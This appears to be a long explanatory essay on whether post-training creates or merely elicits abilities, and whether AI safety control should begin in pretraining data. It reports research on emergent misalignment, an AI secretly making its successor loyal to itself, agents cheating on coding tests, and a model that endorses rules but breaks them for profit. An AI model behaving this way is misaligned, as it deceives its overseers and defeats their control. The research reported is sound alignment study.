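Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the numerator is zero for each, and the model learns nothing from that question. So training needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

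DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, the average score of a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. The model's answers also grew far longer, and it checked earlier steps and changed approach more often, although no one had given it examples of either. Performance jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens, so part of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

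DeepSeek deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning. It argues that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and verification that led to them, so a model that imitates them may not learn to do either. A comparison within the paper also suggests that practice on a particular kind of task matters. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because their tests take a long time to run, and it reports no huge improvement on those tasks over its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.

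### What the base model already had

People who hold the first view can draw much of their reply from DeepSeek's own paper, which concludes that pretrained models "inherently possess substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek thinks this taught it to produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones. The starting score fits this account. Before reinforcement learning, the model succeeded on 15.6% of its attempts at AIME problems with only a plain template for a prompt, so it could already do some competition mathematics.

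The paper's table of intermediate models supports this side better than its conclusion does. To make R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on a starter set of worked reasoning. (The paper describes the set as thousands of examples, while Lambert's book gives a figure of more than 100,000.) That step alone produced a model that scored 59.0% on the AIME, a gain about 70% as large as the one R1-Zero made through millions of attempts. If imitation can do so much so quickly, V3-Base must have been close to having the skill.

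But most of this starter set came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek sampled its solutions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had people and other models rewrite them. The small dataset therefore contains the results of a long search. If a base model learns quickly from it, the model was ready to learn the ability, but this doesn't mean that it already had it.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* makes a similar reply about ordinary assistant behavior. It reports that base models, given example answers and rough hints about what a response should contain, can write responses as similar to those of aligned models as the aligned models' responses are to each other. The hints weaken the result somewhat because they supply some of the content. The result also concerns only similarity, and a response can be similar to a correct one and still be wrong.

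### Lambert's account of elicitation

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on post-training for the Tülu and Olmo models, agrees with part of each view. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he describes post-training as "extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors in the base model". He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine and improves the aerodynamics during the year. The best teams, he says, gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on his team's tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, with most of pretraining unchanged.

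This is close to OpenAI's 2023 view of where ability comes from, but Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis is wrong. He thinks LIMA showed that a few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its chat ratings, but these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He says different data can have effects that are "far from 'superficial'". For example, a base model trained with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems learns to write out a full chain of reasoning and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests.

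Some of OLMoE's 13 points may come from better data in mid-training, which Lambert counts as part of post-training. In a much larger case, SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training and reinforcement learning alone. The firm adds that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from more pretraining over that period.

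Lambert accepts that post-training can teach new skills, citing Raghavendra and colleagues. But he finds it hard to tell when a skill is entirely new, and thinks it is often safer to assume that pretraining already covered it. He thinks the best evidence for elicitation comes from reinforcement learning. Developers once used up to 14.3 million supervised examples to teach a model mathematics, but reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now take a model much further.

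The comparison understates how much training the second method involves, because the model makes many attempts at each problem and each attempt may run to thousands of tokens. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts are on the same scale as the old supervised datasets, and each of its answers could be far longer. With fewer problems, people have to supply less material, but the model may still get a great deal of training.

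### Abilities too rare to use

Lambert's two claims are compatible because "the base model can do it" leaves out how often. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p is small, a user needs about 0.69/p attempts for a 50% chance of at least one success. That is about 700 attempts if p is one in a thousand and about 700,000 if it is one in a million. The user also has to recognize the right answer among the wrong ones. This is easy for code with a good set of tests, but for a medical question or a legal argument the extra attempts may be useless.

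The claim that a base model already had an ability is informative only if it comes with a limit on the number of attempts. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so even an untrained network has some chance of writing a correct proof. If any chance of success counted as an ability, the word would be meaningless. An ability that takes too many attempts to appear is absent for anyone who wants to use it.

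Reinforcement learning clearly gave R1-Zero ability in competition mathematics when the model is allowed only one attempt per problem. Whether it added ability when hundreds or thousands of attempts are allowed depends on what the base model can solve in as many attempts, which the pass@k studies discussed later measure.

Reinforcement learning can reach very rare abilities in stages, even though it learns only from problems the model sometimes solves. For example, a hard problem might take five moves, each of which the base model makes one time in ten. The base model can make every move, but it will solve the problem only about once in 100,000 attempts. The solution is therefore out of reach in practice, and a checker that grades only the final answer will almost never give a reward. Training can start instead with easier problems that need only one or two of those moves. If this raises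 the success rate of each move to nine in ten, the model will solve the hard problem 59% of the time.

The two sides would agree on the facts of this case but describe them differently. The first would say that training made old skills reliable, and the second that being able to put five moves together is itself the skill. The second description seems better for deciding what a model can be used for or what harm it could do, while the first is more useful for choosing a base model to train.

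### Training on tasks with hundreds of turns

The argument is stronger for agents, models that work through a task by taking actions and reading the results. The median software engineering attempt in the Microsoft AI run described earlier took 249 turns. Lambert's talk gives figures of 104 turns for web development and 89 for web research in the same run.

Pretraining text contains few records like these. A public code repository holds a finished program and a series of saved versions, but it seldom includes the commands the programmer ran in between, the error messages, or the failed guesses. More text of this kind would help, but only up to a point, because it shows how other people recovered from their own mistakes. An agent has to continue from its own earlier actions, which may include mistakes no programmer would make, and from whatever the computer returned, and reinforcement learning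 trains it in those situations.

Small improvements in reliability also compound over a long task, so a base model might know every command involved and still almost never finish. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying on track at each turn, and one slip ruins the attempt, it will complete 249 turns about 8% of the time. At 99.9%, it will finish 78% of the time. Real agents can notice and fix errors, so these numbers exaggerate the effect, but teaching them to do that is much of the purpose of the training.

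The prices the companies pay for such training material suggest that they can't simply find it on the web. Xu Chao's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a 2026 report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, relays estimates from SemiAnalysis analysts that the leading laboratories' data budgets will exceed $10 billion this year and that a single high-quality software engineering task can sell for more than $10,000. Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) reports that very little high-quality reinforcement-learning data is public. His team at the nonprofit-funded Marin project made over 100 post-trained versions of one base model, most of which got worse on at least some tests. Public experiments on whether post-training builds ability therefore mostly study a much lighter version of it than the leading laboratories use.

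Defenders of the first view can answer that the agent learned the commands, the error messages and the usual remedies in pretraining. They are surely right, and an agent that had never read any code would fail. The two sides disagree about whether the long sequence counts as something new, just as they do about the five moves, but here the base model's chance of success may be too small to measure.

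### What spending can show

The SemiAnalysis estimate given earlier is the clearest sign of how much Anthropic and OpenAI value post-training. In that estimate, post-training rises from 5% to 55% of their combined computing, while pretraining falls from 67% to 7%. Lambert took the chart from a news site, OfficeChai, which credits SemiAnalysis.

Spending on pretraining may have grown even as its share of the total fell. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending is growing by 3x per year. If the two companies' combined spending grew by between 3x and 4x per year over the eleven quarters from the first quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2026, it rose by a factor of roughly 20 to 45. Pretraining's 7% of the later total would then be two to five times as much as its 67% of the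 earlier one. Post-training would have grown by a factor of 200 to 500.

Not all of that computing teaches the model anything. Lambert points out that long attempts use a lot of memory and that other language models do much of the grading. OpenAI has estimated that monitoring its models' reasoning takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Experiments also take a large share. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for only a small part of spending on research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

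The more basic problem is that companies decide where to spend the next dollar by what it will buy. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an argument that pretraining growth paused because companies ran short of chips and researchers had found cheaper ways to turn computing power into performance. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not do still more post-training on GPT-5, or apply the same methods to the larger GPT-4.5, because the necessary testing and data collection would have taken time while competitors were pressing. None of these reasons depends on where an ability originates. In Lambert's comparison, a racing team can sensibly spend the whole season's budget on aerodynamics, but the car will still need its engine. OpenAI and Anthropic would have the same reason to spend heavily on reinforcement learning whether it created new skills or made old ones dependable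 enough to sell.

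## The case that control must begin in the pretraining data

The two views above disagree about ability, but both leave control to post-training. Other researchers think post-training starts too late. By then the base model has learned from a vast amount of text how people and machines behave, and these researchers expect those patterns of behavior to guide the assistant wherever post-training gave it no clear example.

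Showing that pretraining text affects a base model's behavior is easy, because the model imitates that text. But control must begin in the pretraining data only if these effects survive post-training and developers couldn't get the same result as easily by changing post-training. There is good evidence that the effects survive in small models, but much less that post-training couldn't have produced them.

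### The assistant as a character

The usual explanation, set out for Anthropic by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, treats the assistant as a character in a text. Suppose a story has Linda asking David for a job reference, unaware that he wants the same job. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches the model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots. Post-training then draws out one of them, the assistant, and refines it.

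The idea predates its name. In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished a language model from the characters it simulates. In "the void" (2025), nostalgebraist, also pseudonymous, argued that developers had left the assistant character largely unwritten, so models fill in the rest from other text.

On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, so training a model to give a certain answer makes the assistant more like someone who would give it. This would explain emergent misalignment, the finding that models fine-tuned to slip security holes into code also expressed a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. The effect went away when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. This fits the account, since a person who sabotages code is probably malicious unless they were asked to do it, in which case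 they may only be helping.

A model can also learn how an assistant behaves from descriptions of it. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so. If this happens in general, every story and news report about AI in the pretraining data helps define the assistant. One hint of this comes from Claude Opus 4. When researchers started its reply with words about hiding a secret goal, it completed them with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about AI takeover that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded.

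Some evidence also comes from inside GPT-4o, where one internal feature strongly controls emergent misalignment and responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on human-written documents of this kind did not make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs generated from them did. One interpretation in the paper is that fine-tuning attaches a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one.

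None of this implies that control has to begin in pretraining, because if post-training selects the character, a developer could select a good one then. The argument for starting earlier is that post-training examples can't cover every situation, and the base model's idea of how an AI behaves will fill the gaps. Marks and colleagues therefore favor adding descriptions of admirable AI systems to pretraining or mid-training, especially for traits that are rare in fiction, such as being comfortable with being switched off. They are unsure how complete their account is and expect that much heavier post-training could weaken it, although they did not notice this in 2025.

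### Labeling bad text instead of deleting it

The first experiments on controlling models during pretraining came before most of this evidence. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million weights on 3.3 billion tokens. They wanted the models to avoid generating offensive text, personal information and Python code that breaks the standard style guide.

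Deleting the bad text is the obvious method, but then the model learns nothing from it. In the method that worked best, conditional training, the developer keeps the text and labels it. An automatic scorer R, such as a toxicity classifier, rates each sentence or line xᵢ. The software then puts a control token cᵢ in front of it:

cᵢ = "good" if R(xᵢ) ≥ t, and "bad" otherwise

where t is a threshold the developer chooses. The model trains with the ordinary pretraining loss on the labeled text and so learns what kind of text follows each label. To use the model, the software starts the text with the "good" label and lets the model continue.

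Conditional training cut the average toxicity score of the models' output from 0.0141 to 0.0011, with little loss of ability on language benchmarks but some on a coding test. Filtering also worked well, but it reduced general ability more than conditional training did on two of the three tasks.

Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the labels could come later. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of pretraining and used labels only for the remainder. The score for personal information (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels for the last half and 0.0023 with labels for the last tenth. The team then had another model write prompts to draw out personal information, improving them over ten rounds. The model trained with labels throughout took all ten rounds to score as badly as a fine-tuned model did after one.

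These runs differ in the amount of feedback as well as its timing. The model trained with labels throughout had twice as much labeled text as one of the models given labels only late in training, and about ten times as much as the other. The paper links the result to the quantity of feedback. Showing that timing matters would require two runs with equal amounts of labeled text, placed early in one and late in the other.

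### Refusals in the pretraining text

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, applied a similar idea to models with 1.7 billion weights. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite passages scoring 1 to 3 in an educational style. They turned the worst passages into conversations in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, and then rewrote those conversations as articles explaining the harm. They also inserted a warning tag at 5% of the positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, software can check one token ahead and drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

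Every model then went through instruction tuning that included refusals. Right afterward the models looked alike, and almost none complied with harmful requests. The team next fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems unrelated to safety. The rows below are cumulative from the third onward.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the arithmetic training |
|---|---|
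| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| With rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
| With refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| With moral education articles | 20.0% |
| With warning tags | 8.4% |

This is the best evidence so far for the view. The models behaved the same after post-training, and a difference from pretraining reappeared as soon as someone trained them on something else. (Why ordinary refusal training comes off so easily is a matter for a later section.)

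It's less clear that the material had to come early. Developers normally use conversations in which an assistant refuses a request for post-training, so the experiment partly moved post-training data into pretraining and greatly increased the amount. Maini and colleagues compared early and late use only for the warning tag. The success rate was about 30% when the tag was introduced only in instruction tuning and about 8% when it was introduced in pretraining, but the early version again involved far more tagged text.

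*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, isolated timing by keeping the data sources fixed and introducing the interventions after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. With standard sampling, models were often most robust when the interventions began after 20% to 60%, following an initial phase on safe text only. Starting at the beginning was better when the software steered the model towards safe continuations as it generated text.

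### Changing the text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a more direct test of the persona account. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then mid-trained them on 50 billion more, varying only the text about AI systems. One model was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the team removed most discussion of AI, replacing 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other models were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI system facing a high-stakes choice acts well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training data when the team added them throughout training.

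The team wrote 4,174 questions to measure behavior, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action on those 2,671 questions when given a prompt that identified them as an AI.

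| Text about AI | Base model | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 41% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Bad examples added in mid-training only | 67% | 47% |
| Bad examples added in the last 1% of training | 74% | 48% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 12% |
| Good examples added in mid-training only | 6% | 20% |
| Good examples added in the last 1% of training | 1% | 14% |

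The team wrote no documents for the remaining questions, but good examples throughout training still lowered the base model's rate on them from 40% to 6%, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The effect persisted after post-training, though it weakened somewhat in the models that received the good examples late.

But the post-training in this experiment barely changed the behavior being tested, moving the ordinary model only from 45% to 41%. Its safety examples were mostly about toxicity and misuse, while the test covered behaviors such as deception and seeking power. The result supports the claim that pretraining determines the behavior that post-training doesn't address. It doesn't show what would have happened if the post-training data had covered the same situations as the test.

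Two comparison models in the paper suggest there are other ways to get a low score. The finished 7-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 chose the misaligned action 13% and 14% of the time without the added documents, close to the 12% in the table. These models differ from the others in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show why their scores are low.

Mid-training on public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and dependable AI companion worked much less well than mid-training on documents about specific high-stakes choices. A simple version of the persona account, in which any good role model should help, doesn't easily explain this difference. A model of this size may be unable to apply a lesson from *Huckleberry Finn* to a question about its own successor. Adding the good examples also lowered the average score on seven ability benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, and it did not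 protect against emergent misalignment.

### Toxic text that made correction easier

One row of the table seems to contradict this view. Including bad examples throughout pretraining made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it did better than the model pretrained on ordinary text (27% compared with 41%). The team suggests that the earlier exposure may have made the behavior easier to target in post-training.

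That suggestion comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, a study from Harvard. They trained models with 1 billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of filtered web text, and added different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data.

Their explanation starts from how networks store concepts. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other:

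Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i

When toxicity is rare in the data, the direction that represents it inside the model may lie close to those of unrelated concepts, so pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb them too. In a toy network with four dimensions, adding examples of a rare feature sharply reduced its entanglement with other features. The evidence from the language models is more modest. Simple classifiers recognized toxicity from the internal states of the model trained on the most 4chan text about one percentage point more accurately on average, although the best parts of the network improved more noticeably.

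The effect on behavior was much larger. The figures below are toxicity scores out of 100 on one set of test prompts. Steering means shifting the network's internal states away from toxicity as it generates text.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

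Adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the uncorrected model more toxic, but it reduced toxicity in the models that were later corrected. The reduction was small with SFT and large with DPO or steering. With steering, toxicity began to rise again when the 4chan share of the data went above 10%, though it stayed below that of the model trained without any 4chan text.

This is a serious objection to only cleaning the pretraining data, but most supporters of early control don't recommend that. Conditional training keeps bad text and labels it. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiment, the model trained on only the safest text was the least safe after the arithmetic training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good examples lowered the misalignment rate far more than removing discussion of AI did. Many of those examples described an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. A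 model probably needs to represent bad conduct well to avoid it, and labels or surrounding text can associate that conduct with someone other than the assistant.

The findings also concern different effects of pretraining text, which influences both what a model does by default and how easily later training can change it. More bad text can worsen the default while making the behavior easier to correct, so the net result depends on whether developers correct it. They routinely correct toxicity, but they are less likely to have good training examples for a situation they haven't thought of, and the worse default would remain there.

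Timing may also matter, since the misaligned documents helped only when they appeared throughout pretraining. When they were added near the end, the model was worse than the baseline after post-training. Li and colleagues mixed in toxic text from the start and did not test adding it late.

A clear internal concept of bad behavior could also be a risk. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes small synthetic models whose pretraining data contained varying amounts of a "misaligned" way of doing each task. For harder tasks, this exposure helped misaligned behavior later trained in one area spread to others. The representation that lets a developer suppress a behavior may also let someone else bring it back. Li and colleagues saw no sign of this when they tested steered models with automatically generated attack prompts. The attacks succeeded less often against the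 model trained with toxic data (38.5%) than against the one trained without it (46%).

### Later tests on larger models

The models in these experiments had between 124 million and 6.9 billion weights, and none went through the long reinforcement learning that companies now use. Two later studies came closer to current practice and found weaker effects.

Korbak, by then at OpenAI, was the first author of *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). The team took a base model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained two copies on 340 million tokens of either the good or the bad documents from *Alignment Pretraining*. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, code and reasoning, with no safety training that could confound the comparison.

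On the original two-option questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On most tests in ordinary conversation, good and bad documents had similar effects, and models trained on either did at least as well as the one trained on neither. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document might make misbehavior more salient and so help reinforcement learning teach better conduct, an explanation similar to the one for the 4chan result.

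This negative result covers one set of documents that the model was trained on late. The amount of data is a weaker reason to dismiss it, because the late runs in *Alignment Pretraining* used only about 500 million tokens.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a setting in which an assistant assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of fair rules or by maximizing profit. They mid-trained their largest model, which had 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about charter-following assistants, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favored profit over the charter, the rate dropped to 13%, although the model still endorsed the charter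 when asked about it.

The 2% figure makes the mid-training look weaker than it was. The other 98% of the examples didn't show which motive should take priority, so the model saw 164 clear demonstrations for one motive and none for the other. Still, real post-training data surely contains some examples that reward the wrong motive, and a control method has to withstand them.

Another experiment in the paper came closer to what supporters hope for. Fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. Mid-training on the whole charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion weights. The models learned behavior from the documents that the fine-tuning examples didn't cover, but unreliably. The gain shrank when the team removed demonstrations of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

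Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, the charter documents made a 34-point difference after SFT and an 8-point difference after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the model reasoned in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the most profitable ship anyway.

Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment and that the damage may be hard to undo. It therefore wants models to enter that stage with good habits that last through it. In both of the larger studies, the habits faded at that stage, which weakens one of the main reasons to start early. But Baines and colleagues cite work by Kutasov and colleagues (2026) in which some effects of early training persisted through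 both SFT and reinforcement learning.

Labeling has also been tried at a larger scale. Young describes mid-training Nvidia's open model Nemotron 120B on documents in which AI systems can misbehave in a mode marked by a special token but behave well outside it. The aim is to confine any misalignment learned later to that mode, and Young reports that this kind of selective generalization is achievable.

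### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would need at least three models at frontier scale. The first two would differ only in their pretraining text about AI. One would get ordinary text, and the other would also get examples of AI behaving well. Both would then go through the same full post-training, including safety training and long reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The third would have ordinary pretraining and get the same examples during post-training instead. Researchers would test all three as agents, fine-tune them on something harmless, and test them again.

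If the model with early examples behaved better than both of the others, and adding still more examples to post-training did not eliminate the difference, control would have to begin in pretraining. If the third model caught up, developers could start late without losing anything. Training a fourth model with extra unlabeled bad examples from the start of pretraining would show whether the benefit from toxic text extends to how an agent behaves.

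Each run in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 time for a model with 6.9 billion weights, so a company is unlikely to repeat this several times at full size. A series of smaller models could show the direction of the trend. *Alignment Pretraining* cites work by Ji and colleagues (2025) suggesting that pretraining's influence grows with model size and the amount of data, so the gap between early and late examples should widen as models get larger. The OpenAI result suggests that more reinforcement learning narrows the gap, so the series would have to vary both model size and the amount of reinforcement learning.

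## Why a base model must be prompted into answering, and what prompts recover

The experiments above changed a model's behavior by changing its training text. A prompt can also change a base model's behavior without further training. Any change that no prompt can produce must come from later training.

Given a bare question, a base model often repeats it, adds more questions, supplies background, or gives a rambling or unhelpful answer (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023, *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*). Like the homework page described earlier, these are reasonable ways to continue a document, since many documents that contain a question don't answer it.

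### A sum over kinds of document

The usual account of this comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. To predict the next words of a long document, a model has to infer what sort of document it is reading. If c stands for a kind of document, x for the prompt and y for a continuation, the model's output is a weighted average:

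p(y | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(y | x, c)

Given a prompt x, the weight p(c | x) of a kind of document c is proportional to p(c) · p(x | c), which is how common that kind of document is multiplied by how likely it is to contain the prompt. The model learns the kinds of document in pretraining, and a prompt only changes their weights.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Peru?" and only three kinds of document could contain that question.

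| Kind of document | Weight after the bare question | Chance that an answer comes next | Weight after two question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet of questions | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Forum post | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.117 |
| Quiz with answers | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.881 |

After the bare question, the chance of an answer is 0.60 × 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.95, or about 17%. If two other questions come first, each with its answer, each pair multiplies a document's weight by the chance that its kind of document answers a question. The weights become 0.60 × 0.02², 0.30 × 0.20² and 0.10 × 0.95². Rescaled to add up to one, they give the last column, and the chance of an answer rises to 86%. A third pair would raise it to 93%, but no number of pairs could raise it above 95%, the rate for quizzes. On this account, examples can help the model identify which kind of document it is in,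 but they can't make it better at writing that kind.

Real models may not average in this way. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) suggests that a model might instead settle on the single most likely concept. In the example, such a model would answer 2% of the time after the bare question and 95% of the time after one pair, so its behavior would change in jumps. The example also treats the pairs as interchangeable, whereas Xie and colleagues found that the order of examples mattered even in models they trained on a small synthetic dataset. The sum is best used as a guide to which prompts should work, and it is a fairly good one.

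### Framing and worked examples

The simplest technique is to write the beginning of a document that a good answer would continue. Mayne, OpenAI's first prompt engineer, recalls in *Base Models vs Post-Training* that telling a base model to pretend to be a chatbot was enough to turn it into one. Another prompt described a physics professor at a leading university whose student had just asked a question. This setup makes the model unlikely to continue the text as a worksheet and more likely to give a correct answer.

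OpenAI put solved problems in GPT-4's exam prompts. This is called few-shot prompting, a method OpenAI had made well known in 2020 by showing that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested which parts of such examples matter. They scored the model's replies on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. The figures below are for first replies from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B.

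| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 |
| Three questions with their answers | 6.95 |
| The three answers alone | 6.83 |
| The three questions alone | 4.48 |
| The right answers, each under the wrong question | 5.69 |
| Answers taken from other kinds of task | 3.73 |

The document account predicts the result in the fourth row, because a run of unanswered questions looks like a worksheet. It also fits the six-example result, where putting answers under the wrong questions cut the score to 2.13, because six mismatched pairs are strong evidence of a document whose answers have nothing to do with its questions.

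### Three examples in place of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues first measured how much fine-tuning changes which words a model produces. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in each answer, they gave the base model the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked that token. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7% of the time and in the top three 92.2% of the time. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results. Most of the tokens that differed were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and the differences shrank as an answer went on. The base model usually also ranked first the tokens that conveyed facts.

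This comparison makes the base model look more capable than it is, because the base model is given the chat model's preceding text at every step and never has to start an answer or keep it on topic by itself. Some of the tokens that differ also matter far more than their number suggests. Lin and colleagues found "cannot" and "sorry" among them, and one such word can determine whether the user gets an answer or a refusal.

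The URIAL prompt directly supplies the style in which an assistant answers. Its 1,011 tokens contain a short description of a helpful and harmless assistant, followed by three questions with carefully written answers. The answers open warmly, go through numbered points and end with a summary. One responds to a question about torturing a friend who stole money by offering sympathy, a warning and better suggestions. Language models graded the resulting responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

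| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Much of the effect came from the style of the examples. With ordinary, plainly written examples, Llama 2 7B averaged only 3.18. Its safety score was 1.97 with those examples and 4.29 with URIAL, so three examples also changed how the model handled harmful requests.

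As with LIMA, most of the test prompts had no single right answer, and the graders could reward a model for sounding like ChatGPT, whose layout the URIAL examples imitate. Lin and colleagues say that models may still need tuning for coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

### Two tokens that bring out reasoning

Mathematics is a stricter test because a program can check the answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, October 2026) reports that fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring it close to a version trained with reinforcement learning. The software wrote those two tokens and the model continued from there, with the prompt and weights unchanged.

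They used the base versions of Olmo-3-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. To find a cue, they listed the 20 openings each model was most likely to produce on its own and had it continue each one 16 times on 30 training problems. They then chose the opening that led to the most agreement among the model's final answers, which required no answer key. The cue was a period, a blank line and "Okay" for Olmo, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen.

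Like R1-Zero, the reinforcement-learning (RL) versions were trained without supervised fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct. MATH-500 and AMC 23 are sets of competition problems, and HumanEval tests programming.

| Test | Olmo base | With cue | Olmo RL | Qwen base | With cue | Qwen RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
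| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

On Qwen, the cue matched reinforcement learning on all four mathematics tests but lowered the programming score. On Olmo, reinforcement learning still scored higher than the cue on the two hardest tests, by 12 points on the AIME. Those tests have only 30 and 40 problems, but the AIME gap is large enough to suggest that training did more there than fix the opening of the response.

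On MATH-500, the opening seems to account for nearly all of Olmo's gain from reinforcement learning (RL). Wang and colleagues had one model begin an answer and another finish it. When the RL model wrote the opening and the base model continued, 77.7% of answers were correct, compared with 43.7% when the roles were reversed and 41.7% when the base model wrote the whole answer. In their own training runs, RL raised the probability of the cue from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the models made similar predictions before and after RL.

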